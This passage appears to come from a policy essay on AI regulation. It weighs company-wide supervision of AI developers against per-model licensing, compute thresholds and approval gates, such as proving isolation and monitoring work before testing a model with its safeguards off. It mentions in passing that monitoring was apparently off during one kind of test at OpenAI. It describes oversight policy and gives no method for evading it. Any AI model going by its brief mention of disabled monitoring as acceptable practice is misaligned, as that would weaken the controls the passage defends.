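But a US bank needs a charter before it opens and approval before it merges with another bank, and regulators can order it to stop unsafe practices. Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison therefore supports company-wide supervision with a few required approvals at least as well as supervision without any. Their strictest option includes licences.

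*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how free speech protections and administrative law could also make model licensing vulnerable in US courts. Supervising a company's security would probably raise fewer free speech questions than forbidding it to publish a model's weights.

### Company-wide supervision with one or two gates

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP, or spending $100 million on the compute for one, would bring the whole company under supervision. Its duties would cover its security, its staff and all its models, however small. The problems of counting compute would remain, but they would matter less because a company would need to cross the threshold only once to be covered.

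Lawmakers could also require the company itself to hold a licence. The development licence that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind was similar. A company would have to show that its security was good enough before its first large training run, and it could lose the licence if its practices deteriorated, but it would not need permission for each model. Such a rule would have made OpenAI prove its general security before 2026, though it might not have revealed that monitoring was off during one kind of test.

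Another version would require companies to pass checks before particular steps, such as testing a model with its safeguards off or publishing its weights. OpenAI could then have trained the July model without a permit, but it would have had to show, before the test began, that its isolation and monitoring worked. Amodei's principles would go further, putting evaluators inside each company and creating powers to block training, internal use and release.

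A law that combined supervision of companies with approval gates for models would have to settle what happens to pending approvals when a company fails an audit. Suspending all of them would give companies a strong reason to comply, but a mistake by one team could then delay every model awaiting approval. Lawmakers might reserve suspension for failures that affect every model, such as poor protection of the weights.
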